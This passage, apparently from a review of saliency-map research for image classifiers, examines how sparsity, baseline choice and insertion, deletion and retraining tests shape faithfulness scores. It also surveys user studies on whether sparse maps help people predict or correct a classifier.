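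In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) hold that masks that only select a set of pixels, without ranking them, are less suitable for these tests. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a network to rank every pixel. Each training step draws a random number k, keeps the k highest-ranked pixels and rewards the ranking if the classifier's output stays close to the original. Averaged over all values of k, this reward is the area under the insertion curve. Because Ra-NEM is trained to maximise this area, its insertion scores are not independent evidence of its quality.

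A single ranking of pixels can be best at every size only if the best set of k pixels always lies within the best set of k + 1, a condition that Møller and colleagues call monotonicity. Suppose pixel A alone gives a probability of 0.6 and B or C alone gives 0.3. B and C together give 0.9, A with either of them gives 0.7, and all three give 0.9. The best single pixel is A, but the best pair is B and C. A ranking that starts with A has a larger insertion area (0.6 + 0.7 + 0.9 = 2.2) than one that starts with B and C (0.3 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.1). An optimal two-pixel mask would therefore score lower on the insertion test than a map that is worse at two pixels.

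Møller and colleagues also show that the insertion and deletion areas add up to 1 if both tests fill the hidden pixels the same way. In their formula, however, deletion removes the lowest-ranked pixels first. The usual deletion test starts with the highest-ranked pixels, so it can still reveal the cat's second eye when insertion does not.

It is fairer to test a sparse map only up to the last pixel it marks, and to compare it with other maps cut to the same number of pixels. If the full curve is needed, averaging over many random orders of the tied pixels at least keeps their position from affecting the result.

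### How the baseline can decide the winner

The values that replace removed pixels are called the baseline. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, show that the choice of baseline matters even for a linear classifier. If the score is 3a + b and the two pixels have values a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, replacing the first pixel with black lowers the score by 0.3 and replacing the second lowers it by 0.9, so the second looks more important. Adding noise that averages 0.5 reverses the order, because it changes the score by 1.5 when added to the first pixel and by 0.5 when added to the second. Picard and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers, integrated gradients, occlusion, RISE and the gradient multiplied by the image are optimal with a black baseline, while the simple gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal with added noise.

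They then compared more than 15 attribution methods for a ResNet-50 on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The deletion ranking changed greatly with the baseline. The insertion ranking was much more stable across 11 baselines, but this was because insertion starts from an image made entirely of filler and gets about 80% of its score from images unlike those the network was trained on. It may therefore give the best score to whichever map restores a recognisable image soonest. Deletion gets about 80% of its score from images that are still fairly normal.

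This difference matters especially for sparse maps, because only the first few steps of the test carry information. Those steps alter a small part of a real photograph in a deletion test, whereas in an insertion test they add a few pixels to a canvas that is otherwise all filler.

None of the existing baselines removed information well without making the images unnatural, and inpainting did not solve the problem. Picard and colleagues propose a filler image optimised to make the network's last hidden layer all zeros, which improved this trade-off. *Learn to Rank* (2026) instead averages its scores over black, average-colour and blurred baselines. Averaging makes it harder to get a good score by choosing a convenient baseline, but it can also hide how much the results differ between baselines.

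A map's breadth can also affect its score. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) tests maps for networks that label every pixel. It found that insertion tended to favour broader maps, while deletion ranked the methods differently, so it uses insertion as a supplementary check and does not rank methods by it alone.

### Sparsity from a black baseline

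Some attribution methods also use a baseline image, usually a black one, to compute the map. Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021), in *GANMEX*, replace the black image with one from a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce realistic pictures. To explain why a classifier chose "0" rather than "6", for instance, their method generates a 6 that resembles the original 0 as closely as possible. A good map should then mark only the strokes that differ, so they expect that sparser maps of this kind are more likely to be correct.

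Yet they found that integrated gradients with a black baseline produced maps about as sparse as those from some of the better methods. A black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, and they suspected that some of the sparsity came from wrongly hiding important features this way.

The table compares the two baselines for integrated gradients. The removal score measures how quickly the preference for the original class over the alternative falls as the 100 top-ranked values are inverted, and a higher score is better.

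| Data | Gini index, black | Gini index, GANMEX | Removal score, black | Removal score, GANMEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.909 | 0.919 | 0.614 | 1.421 |
| House numbers | 0.606 | 0.783 | 0.346 | 0.921 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.565 | 0.626 | 0.298 | 0.494 |

On MNIST, the maps are almost equally sparse by the Gini index, but the removal score is more than twice as high with GANMEX. The comparison favours GANMEX, which is designed to explain why a classifier prefers one particular class over another, but it still shows that the Gini index is a poor indicator of a map's faithfulness.

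A black baseline gives black pixels zero attribution, even when the classifier relies on them. A deletion test that fills pixels with black cannot detect this error, because replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing, so the zeros appear correct. Inverting the pixels, as Shih and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

### Retraining the classifier

Removing pixels can lower a classifier's accuracy because those pixels contained evidence or because the network never learned to handle damaged images. ROAR (remove and retrain) is meant to separate these causes. It removes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new classifier on the result and measures its accuracy. A large drop suggests that the map found informative pixels. DiffROAR trains two classifiers, one on images that keep only the highest-ranked pixels and one on images that keep only the lowest-ranked,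 and subtracts the second classifier's accuracy from the first's.

Retraining on the altered images makes them familiar to the classifier, but it also changes what the test measures. If the original classifier used only the left eye of every cat, a perfect map would mark the left eye. ROAR would remove it, the new classifier would learn to use the right eye, and accuracy might not fall. ROAR therefore measures how much information the marked pixels contain that the rest of the image lacks. A sparse map usually leaves some duplicate evidence unmarked, so this measure can differ considerably from how well the map shows what the original classifier used.

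The pattern of removed pixels can reveal the class. If a map traces a handwritten 3, removing the pixels it highlights leaves a gap in the shape of a 3, which the new classifier can learn to recognize. The better the map outlines the digit, the more this effect hides the map's quality.

Ties are another problem for DiffROAR. Many pixels in a sparse map have a value of exactly zero, so the lowest-ranked pixels are an arbitrary selection of these. If the software breaks ties by position, the selected pixels may form a solid strip of the photograph, which is easier to recognise than scattered pixels. Ties probably had little effect on the DiffROAR scores of Gong and colleagues, because gradient maps from adversarially trained networks have few exact zeros.

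Shih and colleagues also ran ROAR on MNIST. With integrated gradients, the area over the accuracy curve (higher is better) was 0.176 for the black baseline, 0.249 for GANMEX, and 0.295 when the baseline was the nearest training image of the other class. The maps from all three baselines had a Gini index between 0.909 and 0.919.

### Scrambled networks and known answers

A map that explains a classifier should change if the classifier does. In a cascading randomisation check, researchers replace the network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and recompute the map. On MNIST, Shih and colleagues found that integrated gradients, DeepLIFT (a related attribution method) and occlusion with a black baseline still showed the shape of the digit after randomisation. Integrated gradients multiply by the difference between the image and the baseline, so the digit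 appears in the map whatever the network computes. The black background also keeps such a map sparse after randomisation.

Post-processing can make a sparsity score uninformative when a saliency method is tested by randomising the network's weights. If a method keeps only the top 10% of entries, its map has at least 90% zeros and a Gini index of at least 0.9, even for a network with random weights. Evaluators therefore need to compare which pixels the map marks before and after randomisation. A clear change is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the weights and still mark the wrong pixels.

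Artificial images allow a more direct check. The BAM dataset consists of objects pasted onto background scenes, and Shih and colleagues used it to make four classes by pairing a pizza or a stop sign with a bedroom or a bamboo forest. If two classes differ only in the object or only in the scene, the map should mark the part that differs. The researchers scored each map by dividing its average attribution in the shared area by its average in the area that differs, so a lower score is better.

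| What differs | Black baseline | GANMEX |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 0.711 | 0.459 |
| Scene | 2.440 | 1.027 |

When only the scene differed, integrated gradients with a black baseline marked the irrelevant object more than twice as strongly as the scene. Even with GANMEX, it marked the two about equally. A map concentrated on the object would look tidy but be wrong in this case.

However, the known answer describes what separates the classes, which may be more than the classifier uses. If the network recognised the forest from a single stalk of bamboo, a faithful map would mark only that stalk. The map's average over the whole scene would then be low, so it would score poorly on this test.

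### Masks that can justify the wrong answer

If a mask keeps a small part of an image and the classifier still gives its original answer, that part did not necessarily cause the answer, because the positions of the greyed-out pixels can also carry a signal. Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) show this in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*. Their classifier was at least 99% sure that one photograph showed a bird and gave "frog" a probability of at most 1 in 100,000. An optimiser still found a mask for "frog" with an insertion area of 0.71, even with a total variation penalty. The mask for "bird" scored about 0.90.

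They therefore borrow two requirements from logic. A method is complete if it can justify the answers that the classifier gives, and sound if it can't justify the others. For a given class, let f be the probability on the full image and g the insertion area of the mask for that class, with grey as the filler. Apart from small thresholds that prevent tiny probabilities from dominating, the scores are

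completeness = min(g/f, 1)

soundness = min(f/g, 1)

For one of their photographs, the classifier gives probabilities of 0.67 for "desk" and 0.13 for "desktop computer". With a weak total variation penalty, the insertion areas are 0.70 and 0.29. Completeness is perfect, but the area for "desktop computer" is more than twice the classifier's probability, so soundness for that class is only about 0.45. A penalty ten times as strong reduces the areas to 0.65 and 0.15. Completeness for "desk" falls slightly, to 0.97, while soundness for "desktop computer" rises to about 0.9.

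Gupta and colleagues find their masks by optimisation, with an L1 penalty to keep the masks small. They fill the hidden area with another photograph, so the marked pixels have to support the class despite competing content. They tested the method on 1,000 Imagenette photographs and took the worst completeness and soundness over all classes for each image.

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion | Completeness | Soundness |
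|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues, standard | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Same, weaker total variation penalty | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Same, mask at full resolution | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Phang and colleagues | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Random ranking | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Blob in the centre of every image | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Choosing a method by its insertion score would favour the less smooth masks, which are also the easiest to misuse. The random ranking did better on deletion than the standard method, so that test provided little information here. The central blob matched the standard method on insertion without using the classifier, because photographers usually put the subject in the middle. On random corners of the photographs, the blob's insertion score fell to 0.62. Ties also affected these experiments. Some masks showed odd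 horizontal lines because many entries were exactly 1 and the software put them in its default order.

A method can also achieve soundness trivially. The network of Phang and colleagues returns the same mask for every class, so it never produces a mask tailored to a wrong one. When Gupta and colleagues made their own method do the same, its soundness rose sharply.

These results suggest that smoothness makes a mask more trustworthy, but small size alone does not. Suppose a linear classifier adds contributions of 2, 1, −1, 2 and −1 from five pixels and answers "cat" if the total is positive. The total is 3, so the answer is "cat". A mask that keeps only the third pixel has an L0 count of 1, the lowest possible for a non-empty mask, but its total of −1 seems to support "not cat". If the mask must instead cover three neighbouring pixels, the possible totals are 2, 2 and 0, and none supports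 the wrong answer. Gupta and colleagues prove more generally that, after a random shuffle of the inputs, a sufficiently long unbroken stretch can, with high probability, support the classifier's answer but not the opposite one.

### Comparing sparser and denser maps directly

Caicedo and colleagues compared their method, NObSP, with Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ (a variant that weights positive gradients differently) and Eigen-CAM. Eigen-CAM takes the network's feature maps for one image, finds the pattern across them that accounts for the most activity, and scores each cell by how strongly the pattern appears there.

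For the deletion score in this study, the researchers rank patches instead of pixels, black them out in ten steps and add up the drop in the class probability. A higher score is therefore better, the reverse of the usual deletion score. They chose patches because all the methods scored close to zero on a pixel-level test, which is too fine for such coarse maps. Their sparseness formula is close to Hoyer's.

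| Network and data | Sparseness, Grad-CAM | Sparseness, Eigen-CAM | Deletion, Grad-CAM | Deletion, Eigen-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.258 | 0.617 | 0.629 | 0.647 |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 0.404 | 0.695 | 0.718 | 0.632 |
| ResNet-18, skin lesions | 0.472 | 0.718 | 0.582 | 0.534 |
| EfficientNet-B0, CIFAR-10 | 0.289 | 0.529 | 0.551 | 0.521 |
| EfficientNet-B0, TinyImageNet | 0.599 | 0.758 | 0.720 | 0.659 |
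| EfficientNet-B0, skin lesions | 0.545 | 0.812 | 0.561 | 0.559 |

Sparseness did not predict the deletion score in either direction. Eigen-CAM was the sparsest of the four methods in every configuration. It had the lowest average score over the 12 combinations in the main deletion comparison, 0.582 compared with 0.614 for Grad-CAM, but the best score for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

The comparison does not prove that sparsity made Eigen-CAM worse, because Eigen-CAM doesn't use the class score and may mark whatever dominates the feature maps, whether or not it supports the class. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ are more alike, so they make a better comparison. On skin lesions with EfficientNet-B0, Grad-CAM++ was sparser than Grad-CAM (0.699 compared with 0.545), but the two methods' deletion scores were nearly equal, at 0.563 and 0.561.

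The same two methods differed more in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), which tested both on a small network using 200 photographs of hand signs. The Grad-CAM++ maps were tight around the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and a little beyond.

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion | Average loss of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
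| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 | 53.7% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 | 97.4% |
| Random ranking | 0.211 | 0.605 | – |

The paper concludes that the sharper maps are less faithful because the network combines evidence from the whole hand. The last column exaggerates the difference because it measures the loss when the image is multiplied by the map. A compact map hides more of the image, so it scores worse even if its ranking is excellent. Grad-CAM also does better on the insertion and deletion tests, which depend only on the ranking. But the evidence is limited, since the researchers judged the maps' sparsity by eye and tested only one network on one task.

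Removing weights from a network, or pruning it, can affect the sparsity and faithfulness of its maps differently. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, the sparsity of simple gradient maps, measured by the Gini index, peaked with about 10% of the weights removed, and their faithfulness peaked at about 20%. For integrated gradients, sparsity peaked at about 20%, but faithfulness improved only with moderate or heavier pruning. In both cases, choosing the network with the sparsest maps would have missed the most faithful ones.

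Mehrpanah and colleagues describe a trade-off between a gradient map's simplicity and its faithfulness. They define the loss of faithfulness as the difference in graininess between the network and its smoothed substitute, so removing grain counts as a loss by definition. Their result does not show whether the missing detail affected the decision.

### Adjusting for the classifier's confidence

Insertion and deletion scores also depend on how confident each network is, which makes them harder to compare between networks. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, measured this with a vision transformer and pruned versions of it. Pruning makes the network's weights sparse, not its maps, but the same problem arises when a method retrains a classifier to get sparser maps. The table gives averages over 2,000 images.

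| Network | Confidence | Insertion | Insertion divided by confidence | Deletion | Deletion, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.775 | 0.599 | 0.770 | 0.216 | 0.394 |
| Trained further, not pruned | 0.889 | 0.708 | 0.790 | 0.210 | 0.385 |
| 70% of weights removed | 0.857 | 0.662 | 0.766 | 0.180 | 0.317 |
| 90% of weights removed | 0.591 | 0.354 | 0.577 | 0.084 | 0.093 |

The network with 70% of its weights removed has a clearly higher raw insertion score than the original, but most of the apparent improvement in its maps came from the extra training after pruning, which made the network more confident. Dividing each image's score by the network's confidence on that image puts the original ahead by 0.004, which is practically a tie.

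Deleting pixels in a random order is an even more useful control. With 90% of the weights removed, it gives a deletion score of 0.093, nearly as good as the 0.084 from the network's maps, because the network is so fragile that almost any damage to the image destroys its answer. The maps' advantage over a random order is only 0.01, compared with 0.18 for the original network. Zhang therefore recommends controlling for fragility and for the extra training whenever researchers compare networks in this way.

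Dividing scores by the network's confidence does not change the ranking of two maps for the same network and image, because it scales both scores by the same factor. But it gives more weight to images on which the network was unsure, so it can change how the two mapping methods rank on average over many images.

### When sparsity is a good assumption

The best argument for a sparsity penalty is statistical. Many methods estimate a map from random masks or noisy copies, so every entry has some error, and setting small entries to zero can remove much of it. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pixels have a true importance of 1, the rest have 0, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The dense map's squared errors total about 400. Setting every entry below 0.6 in absolute value to zero reduces the total to about 17, because it removes nearly all of the noise and few of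 the important pixels. A simpler true map also takes fewer runs of the classifier to estimate, according to the theorem of Luo and colleagues.

If the same total importance is instead spread evenly, with 0.01 in each of the 10,000 pixels, no single pixel stands out from the noise. The entries of the dense map still add up to about 100, give or take 20, so the evidence is visible in the sum. After the same thresholding, the expected sum is only about 3, and the map looks almost empty even though the decision depends on the whole image. Averaging over regions would preserve this evidence, which is one reason to penalise whole patches or wavelet coefficients instead of single pixels.

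Texture evidence is often spread across an object. For example, a classifier might label an image "zebra" whenever at least 20 of the animal's 100 striped patches are visible. Any 20 patches would then form a smallest sufficient mask, so two runs could mark entirely different parts of the zebra and both be correct. Either mask would score as well as possible on insertion, but no map could score well on deletion, because the label would not change until 81 patches were removed. A poor deletion score would therefore reflect the redundancy of the stripes rather than a fault in the map.

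Before choosing a penalty, developers can check which situation they are in by running the classifier on two copies of the image, one with only the top 5% of pixels kept and one with those pixels removed. If the first copy preserves the answer and the second loses it, a sparse map is a reasonable summary of the decision. If both copies preserve the answer, the image contains duplicate evidence that the map leaves out. If neither copy preserves it, the decision depends on both the marked pixels and others, and a 5% map is too sparse. SSplain's results on retinal images resemble this last case, since its insertion and deletion scores worsened as the limit on pixels became stricter.

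## Do sparse maps help people understand a classifier?

Even a faithful map is useful only if people can learn something from it, and many researchers expect sparsity to help. *Smaller is Better* describes sparser maps as more comprehensible, and *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanations for object detectors, predicts that concentrated maps will improve users' understanding and trust.

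The expectation that sparse maps help people combines three claims, each needing a different experiment. Researchers test whether people prefer sparse maps by asking them to rate maps or choose between them. They test whether people find the relevant region faster by timing them as they search an image, and whether people understand the classifier better by asking them to predict its output or spot its mistakes. Checking maps against expert knowledge, as the SCOPE and SSplain studies did, tests none of these claims. Maps that do well in one kind of experiment may not do well in another. Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* and notes that people often rate maps highly without performing any better with them.

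### What people prefer

The 65 students who rated maps for Bhusal and colleagues also compared them side by side. When asked which map was most comprehensible, 58% chose the one from adversarial training with smoothing, 27% the one from adversarial training alone and 15% the one from ordinary training. The ordinary maps were the densest, and students often called them too noisy. But sparsity can't explain the choice between the other two, because the maps from adversarial training alone were slightly sparser, with a Gini index only 0.01 higher on each dataset. Students described these maps as sharp but incomplete, with structure missing around the object. They apparently wanted a clean background and a whole object, and a sparsity penalty provides only the clean background.

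Instructions can also bias participants toward sparser maps. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) asked 43 participants to pick the clearest heatmap for each image, but told them to avoid regions so broad that they became uninformative. Their choices are weak evidence of what people would prefer without that instruction.

In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons gave saliency maps the lowest average score of all the explanation types. One complaint was that the maps marked the most obvious anatomy and neglected the transitional areas nearby, where surgery is most dangerous. A sparsity penalty could make this worse, since weakly marked areas are the first to drop to zero.

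### Finding the relevant region faster

*Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (2016) describes a search task that could be used to study this question. Participants look for every 2 in a 10 by 10 array of handprinted digits, while a simulated classifier darkens each digit according to its confidence that the digit is a 2. Comparing search times with this graded shading and with marks on only the few most likely digits would directly test the effect of sparsity.

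Clinical studies have timed doctors without making that comparison. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (2025), Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues tested a sparse BagNet, a classifier for early diabetic eye disease. It scores small overlapping patches of a retinal photograph separately and bases its output on the average score. An L1 penalty during training makes the map of patch scores sparse, and the map shows exactly what each patch contributed to the output. Six ophthalmologists judged 60 photographs at each of three levels of help.

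| Help | Accuracy | Time per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 15.2 s |
| Classifier's answer and confidence | 75.8% | 15.9 s |
| The same, plus boxes around the highest-scoring patches | 78.6% | 11.7 s |

The researchers had chosen photographs on which the classifier was right 75% of the time, so its answer alone accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. The boxes, at most 12 per photograph and together covering no more than 5% of it, mainly saved time. They saved even more time on healthy eyes, which have no lesions to find, so locating lesions faster can't be the only reason. Three of the six readers also co-wrote the study.

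None of the readers given sparse maps saw a dense map for comparison. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 images about 25% faster with Grad-CAM heatmaps, which have no sparsity penalty, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. They had already read the same scans without the heatmaps, so familiarity may explain some of the improvement. Still, the time savings were similar with and without the L1 penalty, so there is little reason to credit the penalty for them.

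### Predicting and correcting the classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested understanding directly with 1,150 participants in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. Each participant studied five images with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, a saliency map. They then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images without maps, and repeated the procedure twice. Hiding the maps during the test matters because a map can give away the answer. As a control, one group studied maps of visually striking areas, computed without the classifier.

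Each of the three tasks used a different classifier. The first told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. The second distinguished two families of leaves that laypeople can't easily tell apart. The third confused kit foxes with red foxes, and it had misclassified half of the images shown. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions over the three rounds.

| Training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
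|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Simple gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

Grad-CAM helped most with the huskies. The simple gradient was among the weakest methods for huskies but among the best for leaves. A coarse map is probably enough to highlight snow, whereas leaf veins require fine detail. None of the six methods tested improved people's predictions for the foxes.

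Colin and colleagues also estimated each map's complexity from how well it compresses as a JPEG file. The least complex maps were the most useful in the husky task, but the results of the leaf task were inconclusive. This is indirect evidence for simple maps but not for sparse ones, because a smooth Grad-CAM map with few zeros can compress very well, while a sparse map of scattered dots compresses badly. Deletion scores were no better a guide to usefulness, since the relationship was weak and possibly negative.

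The visual similarity of the two classes' marked regions was a stronger predictor. A map can show that the classifier used a fox's ears, but not whether their shape, size or colour mattered. Marking a smaller part of the ear doesn't show this either.

Other experiments found small effects. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), 64 people predicted a classifier's output correctly 60.7% of the time with maps and 55.1% without. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people used maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a classifier and were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

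*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could correct a classifier, in 19 experiments with 50 participants each. In the main task, participants saw four possible answers for a photograph, each with its own explanation but no class name, and picked the one they thought was correct. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they picked correctly 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right but only 26.4% when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With BagNet, a relative of the eye-disease classifier, the figures were 45.6% and 32.0%.

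Müller's review suggests that switching saliency methods rarely has much effect on whether maps help people, and that the task matters more. Maps usually helped people judge the AI only when the AI was wrong, and helped them judge the image only when the AI was right.

### An experiment that varies only sparsity

None of these experiments isolates the effect of sparsity. Bhusal and colleagues changed the classifier along with the map, and the studies by Colin, Kim and their colleagues compared methods that also differ in smoothness and in what they measure. *MorphoSHAP* asked people to name the object in a masked image, but kept the masked region the same size for all four methods. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) asked 200 people which object a heatmap pointed to, but compared maps with and without a new processing step.

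A direct test would keep the classifier, saliency method, images and colours the same and vary only the share of the map shown, for example the top 2%, 10%, 50% or all of it. Each person would see only one level, rate the maps, search for the marked evidence in a timed task, and then predict the classifier's answers for new images shown without maps. The classifier should be wrong on half of these new images. One control group would get no maps, and another would get equally sparse maps from other images. A further group could see the same number of pixels gathered into one connected region, to separate the effect of sparsity from that of compactness.

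Such an experiment needs more people than usual. If individual scores vary as much as they did in the 2020 study, which had a standard deviation of 11 points, detecting a five-point difference between two groups with 80% power requires about 76 people per group, compared with about 30 in the study by Colin and colleagues.

### Pixels that convince only the classifier

At the extreme, a sparse map would mark only the few pixels that the classifier needs. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for such subsets by backward selection:

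1. Mask each remaining pixel in turn, using the average value over all images as the filler, and record the classifier's confidence.
2. Permanently remove the pixel whose loss lowers the confidence least. Repeat until no pixels remain.
3. Restore the pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches a threshold, such as 99%.

This takes about 525,000 runs of the classifier for a 32 by 32 pixel CIFAR-10 image. An ImageNet photograph would need about 4 billion runs, so the researchers instead ranked its pixels by the gradient and removed 100 at a time.

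On CIFAR-10 images that the networks classified with at least 99% confidence, the subsets averaged 2.2% to 2.5% of the image, or 22 to 26 pixels. Carter and colleagues also ran the original networks on versions of every test image that kept only the 5% of pixels ranked last for removal.

| Network | Accuracy, full images | Accuracy, selected 5% | Average rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 3.5 points |
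| ResNet-18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 1.6 points |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 1.2 points |

With only a random 5% of pixels, accuracy fell to about 10%, which is chance for ten classes. On ImageNet, an Inception network needed an average of 9.1% of a photograph's pixels to stay 90% confident, and those pixels were often near the borders. In one photograph of a pizza, they were mainly on the edge of the plate and the table.

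Four people tried to classify 100 CIFAR-10 images from subsets of their pixels. They were right 19.2% of the time with the selected 5% of pixels, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with 50%, compared with about 94% for people who see complete images. They saw the smaller subsets of the same images first, so memory may have helped with the larger ones. They were not tested on randomly chosen pixels, which might have been easier or harder to recognise.

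Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence in pixels that mean nothing to a person. But a search through so many subsets may also find combinations that the network never relies on in the full image. One ResNet-18 correctly classified 94.8% of the subsets chosen with it, but a second ResNet-18, trained from a different random start, correctly classified only 25.8% of them.

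To show that the subsets contain real patterns, the researchers trained new networks on them alone. The new networks reached 92.5% to 95.0% accuracy on subsets of test images. However, the researchers also used the original network's predicted class to choose the pixels in those test images, so the positions of the pixels could reveal the class. Choosing pixels to support a random class in each test image would show how large this effect is. On ImageNet, retraining on the selected 10% of pixels gave 71.4% accuracy, compared with 64.5% for a random 10%, so even a random selection keeps much of the information.

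The subsets were smaller for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones, but Kelly and colleagues found the opposite for sufficient regions in ImageNet photographs. The two studies define "enough" differently, one by a confidence threshold and the other by the top-ranked class, so the size of a region is not a simple sign of an error. A subset's position can also be an artifact of tie-breaking. For the ResNet-20, the selected pixels clustered along the bottom edge until the researchers broke ties at random.

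### Penalties that make a map look natural

An explanation with only a few pixels can be correct but unreadable. People need to see neighbouring pixels to recognise an ear, even though a network can combine the exact colours of 25 scattered ones.

Total variation, group norms and smooth masks make a map easier to recognise by favouring connected regions. Suppose 25 pixels are enough for the classifier to answer "cat", and the smallest smooth mask containing them has 300 pixels and shows the cat's face. Both masks preserve the answer, but a viewer of the smooth one will conclude that the classifier recognised the face. Carter and colleagues warn that methods designed to match people's expectations can mislead them in this way.

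Their warning doesn't make the scattered mask the better explanation, because Gupta and colleagues found that less smooth masks could more easily be used to justify a wrong answer. Smoothing may remove an artifact of the search or hide something the classifier uses. One check is to fill in the 25 pixels from their neighbours and run the classifier on the complete photograph. If it no longer outputs "cat" while the face is still clearly visible, the face was not enough for the classifier to recognize a cat.

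Developers can also change the classifier instead of the map. Averaging several networks, or randomly dropping 20% of the input pixels during training and testing, made the sufficient subsets larger. Carter and colleagues expect larger subsets to be more meaningful because people recognised more images when they saw more pixels, but they did not test people on subsets from these modified classifiers.

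### Trust without better judgement

In another HIVE task, people saw one answer at a time with its explanation and judged whether it was right. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they believed 72.4% of the correct answers and 67.2% of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. The task had no comparison group without maps, so the result shows that the maps did little to expose errors, but not that they caused the trust. Participants said they would switch to a classifier without explanations only if it were 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate, depending on the risk involved.

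*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) proposes that people compare a saliency map with the one they would draw themselves to justify the answer. If so, a clean outline of the object will persuade people whether or not the classifier used the object, and an odd-looking map will make them suspicious even when the answer is right. A case in *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) fits the second prediction. The AI correctly called a lesion malignant, but seven of eight readers thought its map marked the wrong region, and seven kept their original diagnosis of benign.

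Studies with clinicians show the same gap between ratings and results. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* cites a study in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM highly for understandability and trust. In another, 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions and 88.5% with SmoothGrad maps added. Of the decisions they changed because of the explanations, 31% were wrong. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) reports a study of 12 radiographers whose trust rose with their agreement with the AI, particularly when they saw Grad-CAM maps.

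In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), physicians trusted half of the false AI diagnoses, and heatmaps led to more false diagnoses than any other type of explanation. But each physician saw only one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis with each type, so the particular X-rays may explain some of the differences.

Some evidence goes against this worry. Djoumessi and colleagues found no drop in ophthalmologists' accuracy and no rise in their confidence when boxes were shown on photographs that the classifier got wrong. With only 15 such photographs per task, the study could have missed a modest harm. The husky experiment is more encouraging, because the maps helped people notice that a classifier was using the background. The maps marked snow, which people could recognize as the wrong thing to use. Snow can fill most of a photograph, so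 a strict limit on the marked area might have left much of it unmarked.
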